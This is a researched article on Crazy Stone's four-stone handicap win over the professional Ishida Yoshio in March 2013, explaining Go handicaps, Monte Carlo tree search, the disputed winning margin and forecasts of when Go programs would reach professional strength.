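# Crazy Stone's four-stone win over Ishida Yoshio at the first Densei-sen, March 2013

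## The program and the match of 20 March 2013

Crazy Stone, written by the French computer scientist Rémi Coulom, is a program that plays Go, a board game that originated in China thousands of years ago. On 20 March 2013, at the University of Electro-Communications in Chofu, in western Tokyo, the program beat Ishida Yoshio, a professional of the highest grade, after starting with four extra stones on the board. Earlier that day Ishida had given the same head start to another program, Zen, and won. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but by 2013 no program had beaten a top professional at full-size Go on equal terms, and people measured progress by the head start a program still needed.

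### Go, handicaps and ranks

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the crossings of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A stone stays in place unless the opponent captures it by surrounding it, alone or together with its neighbours. Each player tries to enclose more empty territory than the other. The match used Japanese rules, which give a player one point for each empty crossing they enclose and each stone they capture. A player who places a needless stone inside their own territory therefore loses a point.

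In an even game Black moves first, and White receives komi, usually 6.5 or 7.5 points, for moving second. When the players differ in strength, the weaker one takes Black and has handicap stones on the board before White's first move. The number of stones is the usual measure of the difference. With four stones, Black starts with one near each corner, where territory is easiest to enclose, so White has to invade or fall behind. Komi in a handicap game is usually half a point, which prevents a draw because scores on the board are whole numbers.

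Amateur and professional Go players are graded in dan, on separate scales. One amateur dan equals roughly one handicap stone. Very strong Japanese amateurs are 6-dan or above, and the winner of the 2013 World Amateur Go Championship was due an 8-dan diploma from the Nihon Ki-in, Japan's main Go association. Professional grades run from 1-dan to 9-dan in much smaller steps. They start at about the level where the amateur grades end, so a professional 6-dan is much stronger than an amateur 6-dan.

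### How the program chose its moves

A chess program looks ahead by listing its possible moves, the replies to them, and so on. It scores the positions at the end of each sequence with a formula that adds up the values of the pieces and the squares they stand on. Then it works backwards, assuming each side will pick what is best for itself. In *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs, Plaat (2020) traces this combination of search and scoring to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing.

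Searching ahead and scoring the resulting positions are both much harder in Go than in chess. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), in *Go-bot, Go*, estimate that a player has roughly 40 possible moves a turn in chess and more than 250 in Go, and that a game lasts about 50 moves in chess and 350 in Go. Looking four turns ahead means some 2.6 million lines of play in chess and 3.9 billion in Go. Faster computers could have helped a little with the search, but scoring was the bigger obstacle. A queen is worth more than a pawn almost wherever it stands, whereas a single Go stone has little value of its own. A position's value depends on which groups of stones will survive, perhaps a hundred moves later, and nobody had found a simple formula for that.

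Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) does without the formula. From the position in question the program plays the game out to its end with fast, partly random moves for both sides, and checks who won. A finished game is easy to count. One such playout means next to nothing, but the share of wins over many thousands of them is a usable estimate of who stands better. Schaeffer and colleagues break the method into four steps, which the program repeats until its time runs out:

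1. Starting from the current position, it follows the branches of its tree of possible moves down to a position at the edge. At each fork it favours moves that have won often, but it also gives some attention to moves that it has hardly tried.
2. From that position it plays one random game to the end.
3. It records a win as 1 and a loss as 0, adds the result to the tally of every position on the path back to the start, and discards the random moves themselves.
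4. It adds one new position to the tree.

The tree grows unevenly, deep along promising lines and shallow elsewhere, and the program can stop searching at any moment and still have a move ready. The strong programs also add some Go knowledge. They bias the random moves towards obvious ones, such as saving a stone from immediate capture, or compare the area around the opponent's last move with a set of three-by-three patterns. Many also keep a second, cruder statistic that credits a point on the board whenever the program wins a playout in which it placed a stone there.

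When time runs out, the move with the highest winning percentage is often the wrong one to play, because that percentage may come from too few playouts to be reliable. In an example from Schaeffer and colleagues, one move has won 7 of 10 playouts (70 per cent) and another has won 65,000 of 100,000 (65 per cent). After ten playouts, the first move's true winning rate could plausibly be anywhere between 40 and 90 per cent, while the second's is known to within about a third of a percentage point, so the program plays the second. Schaeffer and colleagues choose the move with the most wins, while other programmers choose the one with the most playouts. The two rules nearly always pick the same move, because step 1 keeps sending playouts to whichever moves keep winning.

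A playout that Black wins counts as 1, whether the margin is half a point or forty. The program maximises its estimated chance of winning and ignores the margin, which leads to odd play when it is well ahead. For example, if an ordinary endgame move would gain two points and wins 97 playouts in 100, but an unnecessary defensive stone inside the program's own territory wins 98, the program plays the defensive stone and loses a point. When every move wins nearly every playout, the differences are mostly noise, so the choice is nearly arbitrary.

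Crazy Stone gave a clear example of this in March 2014, in a four-stone game against Yoda Norimoto, another 9-dan professional. Martin Müller, who co-wrote *Go-bot, Go*, published the game record in *Densei-sen, Chofu, Japan 2014* (2014). By his count, Crazy Stone was 10 points ahead on the board after move 203, with only three small endgame moves left. It then lost 7 points by playing inside its own territory, which left it 3 points ahead on the board and, after half a point of komi, the winner by 2.5. In his blog post *The game between Yoda and Crazy Stone* (2014), Müller wrote of "crazy defensive moves". Coulom said afterwards that he was very proud of the program, and that the first thing he would do at home was work on its endgame.

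The wasted points embarrassed Coulom somewhat but lost no games as long as the playouts gave the right winner. They were sometimes wrong, because random moves seldom produce the one exact sequence that decides a local fight. A few days before the Yoda game, Crazy Stone lost a tournament final to Zen because it had misjudged a race between two groups to capture each other.

### Crazy Stone before 2013

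Coulom had written game programs since boyhood, including the chess program Crazy Bishop, and had a doctorate in machine learning. In 2005 he was teaching at a university in Lille and supervising a master's student, Guillaume Chaslot, who wanted to write a Go program. Chaslot soon left to start a doctorate elsewhere, but Coulom had become keen on the idea and began Crazy Stone that July.

Other researchers, notably Bruno Bouzy, had already tried to play Go by random sampling, without much success. Coulom combined the sampling with a growing search tree and published the method in a 2006 paper under its current name, Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). In May of that year, Crazy Stone won the gold medal on the small 9-by-9 board at the Computer Olympiad in Turin. Researchers who had grown up with chess methods, as Plaat had, were shocked that MCTS skipped moves on purpose. "Yet it worked in Go,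 and much better than minimax", in Plaat's words, minimax being the exhaustive search used by chess programs.

Other programmers adopted the idea within months. Crazy Stone won two big tournaments in Tokyo in 2007 and 2008, but the team behind MoGo, another French program, got most of the publicity by staging matches against people. Coulom felt that neither the public nor his university had noticed his work, became discouraged, and stopped working on Go for nearly two years. He returned because of a 2010 email from Ikeda Osamu, the head of Unbalance, a Japanese games company that was losing sales to the commercial version of Zen. Ikeda wanted to license Crazy Stone, and the first commercial version went on sale in the spring of 2011.

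### The UEC Cup and the Densei-sen

Crazy Stone had won the first two UEC Cups, in 2007 and 2008. The cup is named after the initials of the University of Electro-Communications, which started it after an earlier Japanese competition, the Gifu Challenge, lost its sponsors, according to Coulom's *Crazy Stone wins First UEC Cup*. The sixth cup took place on 16 and 17 March 2013. The University of Electro-Communications (2014) counted 22 entries that year, four of them from abroad, in *「第８回ＵＥＣ杯コンピュータ囲碁大会」企画書*, its plan for a later edition.

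Coulom described the weekend in the forum thread *Crazystone with H4 beats Ishida* (tchan001, 2013). The organisers had more sponsors than before and could pay some travel costs, so several Western programmers came. All the top programs took part except Ginsei Igo. The organisers now required programmers to attend in person, and Coulom thought this might be difficult for North Koreans.

Martin Müller, who was competing with his own program, reported the results from the hall in *UEC Cup final Result* (2013). Zen won all seven of its games on the first day, and Crazy Stone won six. In the knockout on the second day, Crazy Stone beat the Japanese program Aya in the semifinal and Zen in the final. The organisers also arranged a game without handicap between Crazy Stone and Taga Bungo, one of Japan's top amateurs, which Taga won.

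The programs that finished first and second also earned a game against a professional. In June 2012 the University of Electro-Communications and the Nihon Ki-in had signed a partnership, which ran for five years according to the university's *対戦から協調へ* (2017). Under it, the two cup finalists would play a professional every year, at a handicap suited to the programs' current strength. The university wanted a regular measurement that would later show how fast programs had improved.

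The series, 電聖戦 (Densei-sen) in Japanese, has two English names, "electronic holy war" and "Electric Sage Battle", and the second is almost certainly the right one. The three characters stand for electricity, a sage or something holy, and a battle or match. The first translation takes the last two together as 聖戦, the ordinary Japanese for "holy war". The table of human–computer games at computer-go.info gives "electronic holy wars" as the literal meaning, and a magazine account quoted in the blog post *Notch one more for computers* has "electronic holy war". The second translation takes the first two characters together as *densei*, "electric sage". Two major Japanese Go titles, Kisei and Gosei, end in the same character for "sage", and the university used *densei* as a word by itself when it called the prize money 電聖賞, the "Densei prize", in its announcement of the third edition, *第 3 回『電聖戦開催』並びに対戦棋士決定のお知らせ*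 (2014). It would also have been strange for a university and a Go association to organise a holy war against computers.

### Ishida's two games

Ishida was 64 and had turned professional at 15. He had held the Honinbo, a major Japanese title, five times in the 1970s, which earned him the honorary title of 24th Honinbo. In his prime, other players nicknamed him "The Computer" for his accurate counting and endgame play, as the American Go E-Journal noted in *"Crazy Stone" Computer Go Program Defeats Ishida at Japanese UEC Cup* (2013). A year before the match, he had beaten the program Zen on a 13-by-13 board and remarked that it handled its threats carelessly.

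Each side had 30 minutes, then 30 seconds a move. This is fast compared with Japanese title matches, which give each player several hours, and one poster in the forum thread said that a blitz result would not interest him much. Coulom sat at the board and operated the program himself, and said he was a little nervous. He had set it to use 25 seconds a move, which left him five seconds to enter Ishida's move and place the reply.

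The hardware is less certain. Someone in the same thread joked about "a 64-core computer against a 64-year-old pro", and a magazine reporter who visited the cup in 2014 also saw Crazy Stone running on 64 processor cores. In the *Spring 2013 Slow KGS Computer Go Tournament* (2013), on the internet Go server KGS, the program ran on a 24-core PC. Anyone could buy a machine of either size, while Müller's program at the same cup used 1,024 cores of a large Canadian machine and came fifth.

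Ishida first played the runner-up, Zen, which resigned after 222 moves. He then played Crazy Stone in a game that was played to the end and lasted 284 moves.

Crazy Stone's move 52, played in a fight at the bottom of the board, drew the most comment. Takao Shinji, also a 9-dan professional, discussed it in his blog, which a forum member summarised in English. A human player would have thought only of cutting off a single white stone by playing at H4 (column H, row 4). Crazy Stone played J3, which looks like a beginner's mistake. But if White connects at H4, Black can capture the whole group by making a threat at K2 and then playing G6. Takao called J3 the kind of move that a human would overlook. He judged that Black came out of the fight safely ahead and stayed ahead.

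Two later moves, 126 and 224, puzzled people for the opposite reason, because they seemed to answer no threat. Bill Spight, an experienced player in the forum, suggested that in some of the program's random playouts before move 126, White presumably lived at the top of the board, or got a chance to fight for life there, and Black lost. A quiet defensive move made those losses rarer. Spight thought the same was true of move 224, though the danger was much smaller. This was guesswork, but Coulom gave the post a like, and the explanation fits the preference for safety that lost the program seven points against Yoda a year later.

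Coulom posted a graph of the program's estimated chance of winning over the course of the game. His only comment was that the figure "dropped a bit when Ishida invaded at the top", the area that move 126 later made safe.

### By how much did it win?

Sources differ on Crazy Stone's winning margin. The Nihon Ki-in's *History of Topics 2013* (2013) and the university's table of results give 3 points. The American Go E-Journal gave 2.5, and *Densei matches*, an online index of the game records, lists the result as B+2.5, meaning Black won by 2.5 points. A Japanese newspaper report on the day of the match gave 3.5.

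A half-point komi explains why the margin is given as both 3 and 2.5 points. Black finished 3 points ahead on the board, and the komi reduced that to 2.5. Reports of the Yoda game, whose komi is recorded as half a point, differ in the same way. Müller's first report from the hall had Crazy Stone winning by 3, and his published game record has 2.5. A four-stone game that Zen won in November 2012 also had half-point komi, according to computer-go.info. The university's table lists 3 points for 2013 but 2.5 for 2014, apparently because its compiler deducted the komi only in 2014.

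The figure of 3.5 doesn't fit any of this, because it would require a lead of 4 on the board. More likely, somebody added the half point to Black's score instead of White's.

Whichever reported margin is correct, it is a poor guide to how close the game was. A program that gives up spare points for safety tends to win narrowly even when it was never in trouble. Schaeffer and colleagues, who knew the program's habits well, wrote that Crazy Stone had "convincingly defeated" a top professional.

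### What the players made of it

Ishida told reporters that the opening had been almost perfect, and that he realised he was in trouble when the program suddenly began to play calmly. He wondered aloud whether it was a genius. The American Go E-Journal highlighted his admiration for the program's "calmness" and "flexibility". The calm play may well have had the same cause as the wasted stones in the Yoda game. With four handicap stones, Black is ahead from the start, and a search that counts only wins and losses will then tend to rank a solid move above an ambitious one.

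Opinions differed on whether the program played like a human. Ishida said it did not play where he would expect a person to. Spight thought most of its play was strikingly human, particularly in the two top corners. He was rather sorry about that, because he had enjoyed the vague-looking moves of earlier programs that turned out to work much later. Another forum member, Robert Jasiek, blamed the programmers. He thought they had built in so much human knowledge that it pruned away the program's own inventions.

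Ishida also put a grade on his opponent. Crazy Stone, he said, should be about as strong as a Japanese amateur 6-dan.

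## How large a gap four stones showed

Ishida estimated Crazy Stone's strength at amateur 6-dan, but people could still interpret the match in two opposite ways. Either programs had almost caught up with professionals, or they were still far behind and had needed a huge advantage to win. Go players were still discussing this a year later, and one noticed that outsiders thought four stones was either a massive handicap or quite a small one.

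### What four stones are worth

*Go-Go-Go* (2026), a paper on a variant of the game, explains that with the right handicap, each player should win about half the time. Four stones is therefore a good estimate of the gap only if the two sides win about equally often at that handicap. A program that always won with four stones would need fewer.

Nate Morse, an American Go teacher interviewed by Lantz in *go lives*, estimates that a two-stone handicap is worth one and a half extra moves, or about 18 points. Four stones are worth three and a half extra moves, which at the same rate is a little over 40 points, about six times the usual komi. Bill Spight gave another rule of thumb in the forum thread *Man vs Machine article in wired* (yoyoma, 2014), that a player four stones stronger than their opponent should make about three times as much territory.

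In the same thread, a member called skydyr described playing strength in steps of nine stones. The best professionals can give nine stones to an amateur 1-dan, who can give nine to a 9-kyu (kyu grades rank below dan, and lower numbers are stronger). A 9-kyu can give nine to an 18-kyu, and so on down to people who learned the rules a few weeks ago. Skydyr thought very few amateurs ever get closer than four or five stones to a top professional, or two or three to the weakest professionals.

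In 2006, Go programs were generally weaker than 6-kyu, according to *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* (2017). If the best of them were 6-dan by 2013, they had climbed at least eleven grades in seven years and, on that scale, had about four stones left to make up.

KGS ratings support a grade of about that level, at least for Zen, the program Crazy Stone had beaten in the cup final. The American Go E-Journal's *Zen Computer Go Program Beats Takemiya With Just 4 Stones* (2012) gives Zen's rating there as 5-dan in March 2012, and John Power put it at 5- or 6-dan three years later. Ishida's 6-dan remark may have applied to Zen as well. Darren Cook (2013), who translated the Japanese newspaper reports for a mailing list, could not tell whether it covered one program or both, and a press photo caption, Aflo's *The 1st Densei Battle* (2013), links it to the Zen game.

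### Why some players thought it was a long way

The Mainichi newspaper's report was less enthusiastic. In Cook's translation, it said that professional level was "still far away" and that reaching Ishida's level, or perhaps a Honinbo's, would take some time. Cook was unsure which of the two levels the sentence meant, and whether it came from Ishida or the journalist.

When *The New Yorker* covered computer Go in March 2014, John Fairbairn, a regular on the Life in 19x19 forum, objected in the thread *The Electronic Holy War* (gogameguru, 2014) that you could tell the writer was not a proper Go player because he thought four stones was a small handicap. Two months later, Fairbairn argued that amateur players underestimate it too. They can gain four stones at their own level with a bit of hard study, so they imagine that the last four before the top take about the same effort. He said that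 many amateurs who take four stones from a professional see themselves as Formula 3 drivers against a Formula 1 driver, but he thought they were closer to good go-kart drivers.

Other members compared the handicap to a head start in a marathon. One suggested two hours. HermanHiddema thought that was too much, because anyone who can play a professional on four stones is better than the go equivalent of an average runner. He proposed 15 minutes a stone, or one hour for the best programs. But he agreed with Fairbairn that cutting a marathon time from six hours to five is much easier than cutting it from four to three.

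The best reply to all this was that professionals vary widely in strength. Later in *The Electronic Holy War*, a member called badukJr wrote that Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, could give four stones to some other professionals, such as those of the American Go Association, so four stones was not a huge gap. EdLee thought four was too many and three more likely. The American professionals had played Lee in a series in which the handicap rose as they lost. It had reached two stones and was about to rise to three when the event ended early.

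badukJr had a point even if professionals span only two or three stones rather than four, since a program four stones behind Ishida might have been only one or two behind the weakest professionals. But this doesn't answer Fairbairn, who was talking about how hard the remaining stones would be to gain. His evidence came from people, who improve by study and slow down as they get better. It was an open question whether programs would slow down in the same way, and the four-stone result could not answer it.

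### How the handicap had fallen

The earliest full-board win by a program against a professional in computer-go.info's table dates from August 2008, when MoGo beat Kim Myungwan, an 8-dan, with a nine-stone handicap. MoGo ran on a supercomputer with 800 nodes. Crazy Stone then beat Aoba Kaori, a 4-dan, with eight stones in September and seven in December, on an ordinary eight-core machine. Coulom pointed out in *Crazy Stone Wins Second UEC Cup* that no program had beaten a professional with so few stones before.

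MoGo won one of two six-stone games against a 1-dan in February 2009. Zen beat two 4-dans at that handicap in 2010 and a 9-dan, Tei Meiko, in December 2011. It had already beaten the 6-dan Hayashi Kozo with five stones at the European Go Congress in August 2011.

A list of first wins makes the programs look stronger than they were, because it leaves out their losses. In June 2011, for example, four programs played eight games against professionals with a six-stone handicap and lost six of them.

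Zen, which the Nihon Ki-in called the strongest Go program in the world, beat a 9-dan at four stones a year before Crazy Stone beat Ishida. On 17 March 2012 it played two games against Takemiya Masaki and won the first by 11 points with five stones. The organisers then reduced the handicap to four stones, and Zen won by 20 points. Crazy Stone had also already beaten a professional at four stones, when it split two games with Catalin Taranu, a 5-dan, in August 2012.

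Several people had tried to convert these handicaps into amateur grades. Kim put MoGo at 2- or 3-dan after giving it nine stones and losing, according to the British Go Journal's *AlphaGo*. After the seven-stone game, Cook thought Crazy Stone would be 4- or 5-dan by Japanese standards and perhaps 2- or 3-dan by European ones, as quoted in the American Go E-Journal's *Computer Defeats Pro At 7 Stones* (2008). If each stone is worth one grade, Kim's estimate and Cook's Japanese one both imply 7- or 8-dan for a program that needs four stones. Ishida said 6-dan. Estimates based on a single game can be expected to differ by about one or two grades, so Ishida's figure is also approximate.

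### The four-stone games against 9-dans

Ishida won one of his two games, which is the average result that an exactly right handicap would produce. But two games are very weak evidence, because a split can be almost as likely when the handicap is clearly wrong. Suppose that each program had the same chance *p* of beating Ishida. The chance of a split, in either order, is then 2*p*(1 − *p*). This is 0.50 if four stones were exactly right and *p* was 0.5. It is still 0.42 if the programs were clearly too weak for the handicap, with *p* at 0.3, or clearly too strong, with *p* at 0.7. These values of *p* are illustrative, since nobody knows the real one.

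The following year's games, against Yoda, were also split. In *Man vs. Machine*, a 2014 codecentric blog post, Georg Snatzke wrote that only a really strong amateur could hope to beat a professional with four stones, but that the results of both years did not settle how large the gap was.

Adding other events helps a little. From 2012 to 2015, the table at computer-go.info has eight games in which a 9-dan gave a program four stones and the result can be assigned to a player:

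| Date | Professional | Program | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March 2012 | Takemiya Masaki | Zen | Zen |
| 13 June 2012 | Chou Chun-Hsun | Zen | Zen |
| 20 March 2013 | Ishida Yoshio | Zen | Ishida |
| 20 March 2013 | Ishida Yoshio | Crazy Stone | Crazy Stone |
| 21 March 2014 | Yoda Norimoto | Zen | Yoda |
| 21 March 2014 | Yoda Norimoto | Crazy Stone | Crazy Stone |
| 17 March 2015 | Cho Chikun | DolBaram | DolBaram |
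| About 1 September 2015 | Chou Chun-Hsun | Zen | Chou (probably) |

The programs won five of the eight. The tally leaves out an event in Taiwan in November 2012, where Zen won two four-stone games against a group of three professionals that included Chou. The table does not show which two Zen beat.

The result of the last game in the list is less certain than the others. Zen played three professionals with four stones at that event and won once. If the results are in the same order as the players' names, Chou beat Zen. But reading another program's results, Aya's, in that order contradicts Computer Go Adventures (2015), a blog by someone who attended, which reported that Aya lost only to Yu Li-Chun, a 1-dan. If Zen's one win was against Chou, the programs won six of eight games. However, Chou said he had miscounted the compensation in the 2012 game, which makes that win a little less impressive.

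If a four-stone handicap made the games even, programs would win five or more out of eight about 36 per cent of the time, so the record fits a gap of four stones well. It also fits a slightly smaller gap, but it fits a larger one badly. If the programs had only a 30 per cent chance of winning each game, they would win five or more about 6 per cent of the time.

This applies only to the best programs. At the June 2012 event where Zen beat Chou, Chou gave six stones to Fuego, which had won the 2010 UEC Cup, and beat it decisively, according to the Fuego developers' *Exhibition Games*.

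### Even games against amateurs

If Crazy Stone was about as strong as a Japanese 6-dan, it should have lost even games to the best amateurs, and it did. Taga Bungo, about 9-dan by computer-go.info's estimate, beat it three days before the Ishida match. Zen won an even game in March 2014 against Tanaka Yoshikuni, who is about 6-dan in the same table.

A longer test came in October 2014, when Crazy Stone played a best-of-five match on KGS against Franz-Josef Dickhut, a 6-dan amateur and eleven times German champion. Coulom told codecentric (2014), the software company that sponsored the match, that he expected to lose 3–0 and considered his program clearly weaker, though not by a huge margin. Crazy Stone won the first game and lost the next three.

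Dickhut's grade was on the European scale, and Ishida's estimate was on the Japanese scale. By Cook's rough conversion of 2008, a Japanese 6-dan is about a European 4-dan, two grades below Dickhut. One win in four games, with one very close loss, is a respectable score for a player two grades weaker, but it does not suggest that the program was close to professional strength.

The match also showed why a handicap game may make this kind of program look stronger than it is. Dickhut told codecentric (2014) afterwards that programs using Monte Carlo methods are flexible and unflinching when they have a good position. When they are even slightly behind, he said, they try to force their way back into the lead at once, which looks naive or panicky, whereas an experienced player would keep the game vague and wait for mistakes. Crazy Stone had gained a big lead early in the game Dickhut lost, and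 four handicap stones give it a big lead before the first move.

The American Go E-Journal had raised the same worry about Zen's games with Takemiya, which Zen won partly by avoiding fights and relying on its judgement of the whole board. A smaller handicap would force it to take more risks, which could lead to the kind of errors Coulom described in Crazy Stone's losses to Dickhut. In two of the three losses, the playouts made big errors about whether a group of stones would live or die. In one of those positions, he said, Crazy Stone would still have played badly with a thousand times more computing power. A program that could usually hold a four-stone lead against a 9-dan might therefore have been more than four stones weaker in an even game.

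### The limits of the measure

Ishida was long past his prime, having last won the Honinbo in 1975. The best player in Japan in the spring of 2013 was Iyama Yuta, who held five major titles, according to the Nihon Ki-in. No program played Iyama with a handicap in those years. If Ishida was by then one stone weaker than Iyama, which is only a guess, a program four stones weaker than Ishida was five stones weaker than Iyama.

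Thirty seconds a move probably favoured Crazy Stone too. With more time, a professional can read out a fight. Crazy Stone would have run more playouts, but these help little when they are all wrong about the same group. Zen's win over Takemiya might have tested this, but the sources disagree about the time limits. The American Go E-Journal gives 30 minutes each and then 60 seconds a move, and computer-go.info gives three hours.

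These were also exhibition games, so a professional had less reason to prepare for them than for a title match. The only prize the Nihon Ki-in reported was 200,000 yen, which Crazy Stone received for winning.

Preparing for a particular program can greatly increase the handicap a player can give it. In 1995, three trainee professionals who had played the program HandTalk only once before gave it 13 stones, and two of them lost. Three years later Jean-loup Gailly, a far weaker player at amateur 5-kyu, gave the commercial version 17 stones and won, after playing many games to find its weaknesses. Nick Wedd, who runs computer-go.info, thought exploiting known weaknesses had become less of a problem since 2008, because the randomness in Monte Carlo programs makes it harder to steer them into a known mistake.

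It did not disappear, though. Ishida played Crazy Stone only once, but when MoGo played a series of matches in Taiwan in February 2009, on small and full-size boards, everyone who both won and lost against it lost the first game and won the rest. Dickhut, who had practised against the commercial version of Crazy Stone, followed the same pattern in 2014. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes how a Go expert who knew the weak spot of a far stronger program gave it nine stones and won.

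## What people expected in 2013 and 2014

After the match, almost all programmers expected Go programs to make up the last four stones eventually, and a common guess was about ten years. Many Go players were not sure it would happen at all, and some observers thought the programs had stalled and needed a new idea. Earlier forecasts had ranged from ten years to a hundred.

### Two older forecasts

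The hundred-year estimate came from Piet Hut, an astrophysicist in Princeton and a fan of the game. In July 1997, two months after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the *New York Times* article *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* quoted him as saying that it might take a computer a hundred years to beat humans at Go, "maybe even longer". His reason was that a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat every existing program after a few months. *The New Yorker* later attributed the hundred-year prediction to the article rather than to Hut, in a passage reprinted in *Notch one more for computers*.

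The newspaper also worked out why Deep Blue's method would fail at Go. Looking 14 moves ahead would mean examining about ten thousand trillion positions, even after discarding the lines the program could safely ignore. At Deep Blue's speed of 200 million positions a second, a single move would take a year and a half. David Fotland, who wrote The Many Faces of Go, one of the strongest programs of the time, called brute-force search "completely and utterly worthless for Go". His program used patterns and strategic rules he had given it to pick 5 or 10 of the 200 or so possible moves, and examined only those.

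Ten years later Feng-hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's chief engineer, argued the opposite in IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007). He believed that engineers could build a Go machine of world-champion strength within ten years, using the same kind of search as Deep Blue. His argument went as follows:

1. A program can skip most of the tree. It can stop examining a move once another is clearly better, which cuts the effective number of choices per turn to about its square root. It can also drop a line in which one side would stand well even after passing a turn. Together, Hsu thought, the two tricks cut the choices to about the fourth root. For 200 moves that is just under 4, while the square root of chess's 38 is about 6. A machine no faster than Deep Blue could therefore look 12 moves ahead in Go.
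2. Scoring the final positions is expensive, because the program has to search 1,000 to 1,000,000 positions to find out whether one group of stones will live. But most fights are local, so it can store each answer and reuse it until something nearby changes.
3. Hardware would pay for the scoring. A new chip could be 100 times as fast as Deep Blue, 480 of them together would be another 100 times faster, and ten years of progress in chips would add another factor of 100. That makes a million.

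The second step was the weakest. A typical game has more than ten such groups, and the fate of one can affect its neighbours. Hsu wrote only that it was "conceivable" that stored answers would limit the computation needed. He also assumed that top Go players calculate about as deeply as top chess players. He knew such forecasts could be wrong, and his article opened with Herbert Simon's 1957 prediction that computers would win at chess within ten years, when it actually took forty.

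Hsu did not expect Monte Carlo methods to play a significant role in beating the best players. By 2013 they were standard in the best programs, so the date he predicted could still turn out right, but probably not for the reasons he gave.

### A stone a year

By 2013, forecasters could also draw on past rates of progress. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. Zen's rating on KGS had risen by close to one dan a year since 2009. The older figures came partly from the Ing Cup, whose winning program played trainee professionals at a handicap. Progress there averaged slightly under a stone a year but was very uneven. The record handicap fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year and did not change in three others.

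Grace did not forecast when programs would reach professional level, but two handicap games allow a simple linear projection. Crazy Stone beat a professional with seven stones in December 2008, and Zen beat another with four in March 2012. The handicap fell by three stones in three and a quarter years, or 0.92 stones a year. At that rate, it would fall from four stones to zero in another 4.3 years, in mid-2016.

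The projected date depends heavily on which games the line is drawn through. Aoba Kaori, who lost at seven stones, was a 4-dan professional, while Takemiya, who lost at four, was a 9-dan. In *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, on computer-go.info, Nick Wedd counts each professional grade as a third of a stone. On that basis the programs had gained about 4.7 stones rather than three, which brings the date forward to the end of 2014. But the Densei-sen still used four stones in 2013 and 2014, and a line drawn to either event gives a much later date.

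| Handicaps compared | Stones gained per year | Handicap reaches zero |
|---|---|---|
| 7 in December 2008, 4 in March 2012 | 0.92 | Mid-2016 |
| The same, corrected for the professionals' grades | 1.44 | End of 2014 |
| 7 in December 2008, 4 in March 2013 | 0.71 | Late 2018 |
| 7 in December 2008, 4 in March 2014 | 0.57 | Spring 2021 |

All these dates are for an even game against a veteran 9-dan. Beating the best player in the world would take about a year longer for each stone of difference in strength between the two players.

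### About ten years

In March 2014, after Crazy Stone had beaten Yoda, the writer Alan Levinovitz asked Coulom when a machine would win without a handicap. "I think maybe ten years," Coulom said, adding that he did not like to make predictions. *Wired* published the exchange that May, and a blog post, *The Mystery of Go* (2014), reprinted it. Gaining four stones in ten years means 0.4 stones a year, less than half the pace of 2008 to 2012. Coulom didn't explain his figure, but it makes sense if he expected the recent slowdown to last or the last stones to be harder to gain.

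Later accounts left out his "maybe". Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* (2016) said that forecasters had put a win over a professional "at least a decade away".

The philosopher Nick Bostrom also estimated ten years, though his calculation is hard to follow. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he put Zen at 6-dan in fast games as of 2012, improving by about one dan a year, and wrote that if this continued, programs might beat the world champion "in about a decade". But by Wedd's conversion, a professional 9-dan is only about three amateur grades above a 6-dan. Even if the world champion was two or three stones stronger than that, five or six years should have been enough. Bostrom may have counted the nine professional grades as if each were as large as an amateur one, which would give about ten years. This is a guess, and he may simply have been cautious.

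Schaeffer and colleagues, writing in July 2014, believed that programs would "eventually perform as well as Go's human grand masters" if programmers kept refining MCTS with "a dash of knowledge", but they gave no date. They acknowledged that progress had slowed in the past few years. They had some evidence for their view, since the top programs were already level with the best people on the small 9-by-9 board, where the researchers' own program, Fuego, had beaten Chou Chun-Hsun without a handicap in 2009. They had also found that a little Go knowledge in the playouts made programs stronger.

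The small board was an encouraging but not very close precedent. A 9-by-9 game is much shorter, so a random playout has fewer chances to go wrong, and the board has little room for the simultaneous fights that still gave programs trouble on the full board.

One reader of the *Wired* extracts thought "10 more years should do the trick", but found it hard to predict because the budget for Go research was so small. According to Grace, individuals, pairs or university groups had written most of the programs. They had made progress at a rate of a stone a year, and a large company might be faster.

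### Doubts about whether it would happen

In *The Electronic Holy War*, a *New Yorker* article from March 2014, Peter Norvig, a director at Google Research, imagined Google or IBM hiring a team of experts and using a hundred times more hardware than anyone had ever applied to the problem. Even if they were also very clever about system design, learning algorithms and the lessons from neuroscience, he did not know whether that would be enough to produce a Deep Blue for Go. A member called Mef, who quoted the passage, thought this was "putting it lightly" and that programs were a long way from challenging top professionals.

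Levinovitz found the same scepticism among players. Will Lockhart, who directed a documentary about Go, told him that it was an open question whether computers would reach professional level, and that people who knew how strong professionals were felt "not so sure". Fairbairn had argued much the same about the last four stones. A commenter on *The Mystery of Go* predicted "never", without giving a reason.

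Some of the scepticism may have been wishful, since many players saw Go as the last game in which people were safely ahead. The American Go E-Journal's *Wired Magazine on "The Mystery of Go"* (2014) noted with approval that Levinovitz called this view "deeply misguided". Others didn't mind much either way. One forum member, gowan, thought that only programmers were seriously interested in when computers would win, since amateurs were already used to many players being better than them.

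O Meien (2013), a 9-dan professional who had twice won the Honinbo final, wrote that he could not yet imagine a Go professional losing. His column, *見通せない向こう側になにかがありそう* (roughly, "There seems to be something on the far side, out of sight"), appeared in the magazine of the Information Processing Society of Japan. He did not rule out that programs might come close to professionals through a better Monte Carlo method, a combination of several programs, or the sudden appearance of an approach nobody could imagine. He found this nerve-racking as a professional and exciting as a fan.

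He also reported a more optimistic view from shogi, or Japanese chess, where programs had recently beaten professionals. A shogi programmer had told him that Go programs were where shogi programs had been ten years earlier. Shogi programs had stalled repeatedly, but each time they had started improving again. If Go followed the same course, its programs would start beating professionals in about 2023, which is close to Coulom's estimate.

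### Whether programs needed a new idea

O Meien estimated that programs had gained about a stone a year since programmers adopted Monte Carlo methods. The four-stone win in 2012 had made him expect much more, but the gap to the top players did not narrow over the following year. He acknowledged that this might be a period of preparation for the next leap, but he could not tell whether the current approach would ever let programs play professionals on even terms.

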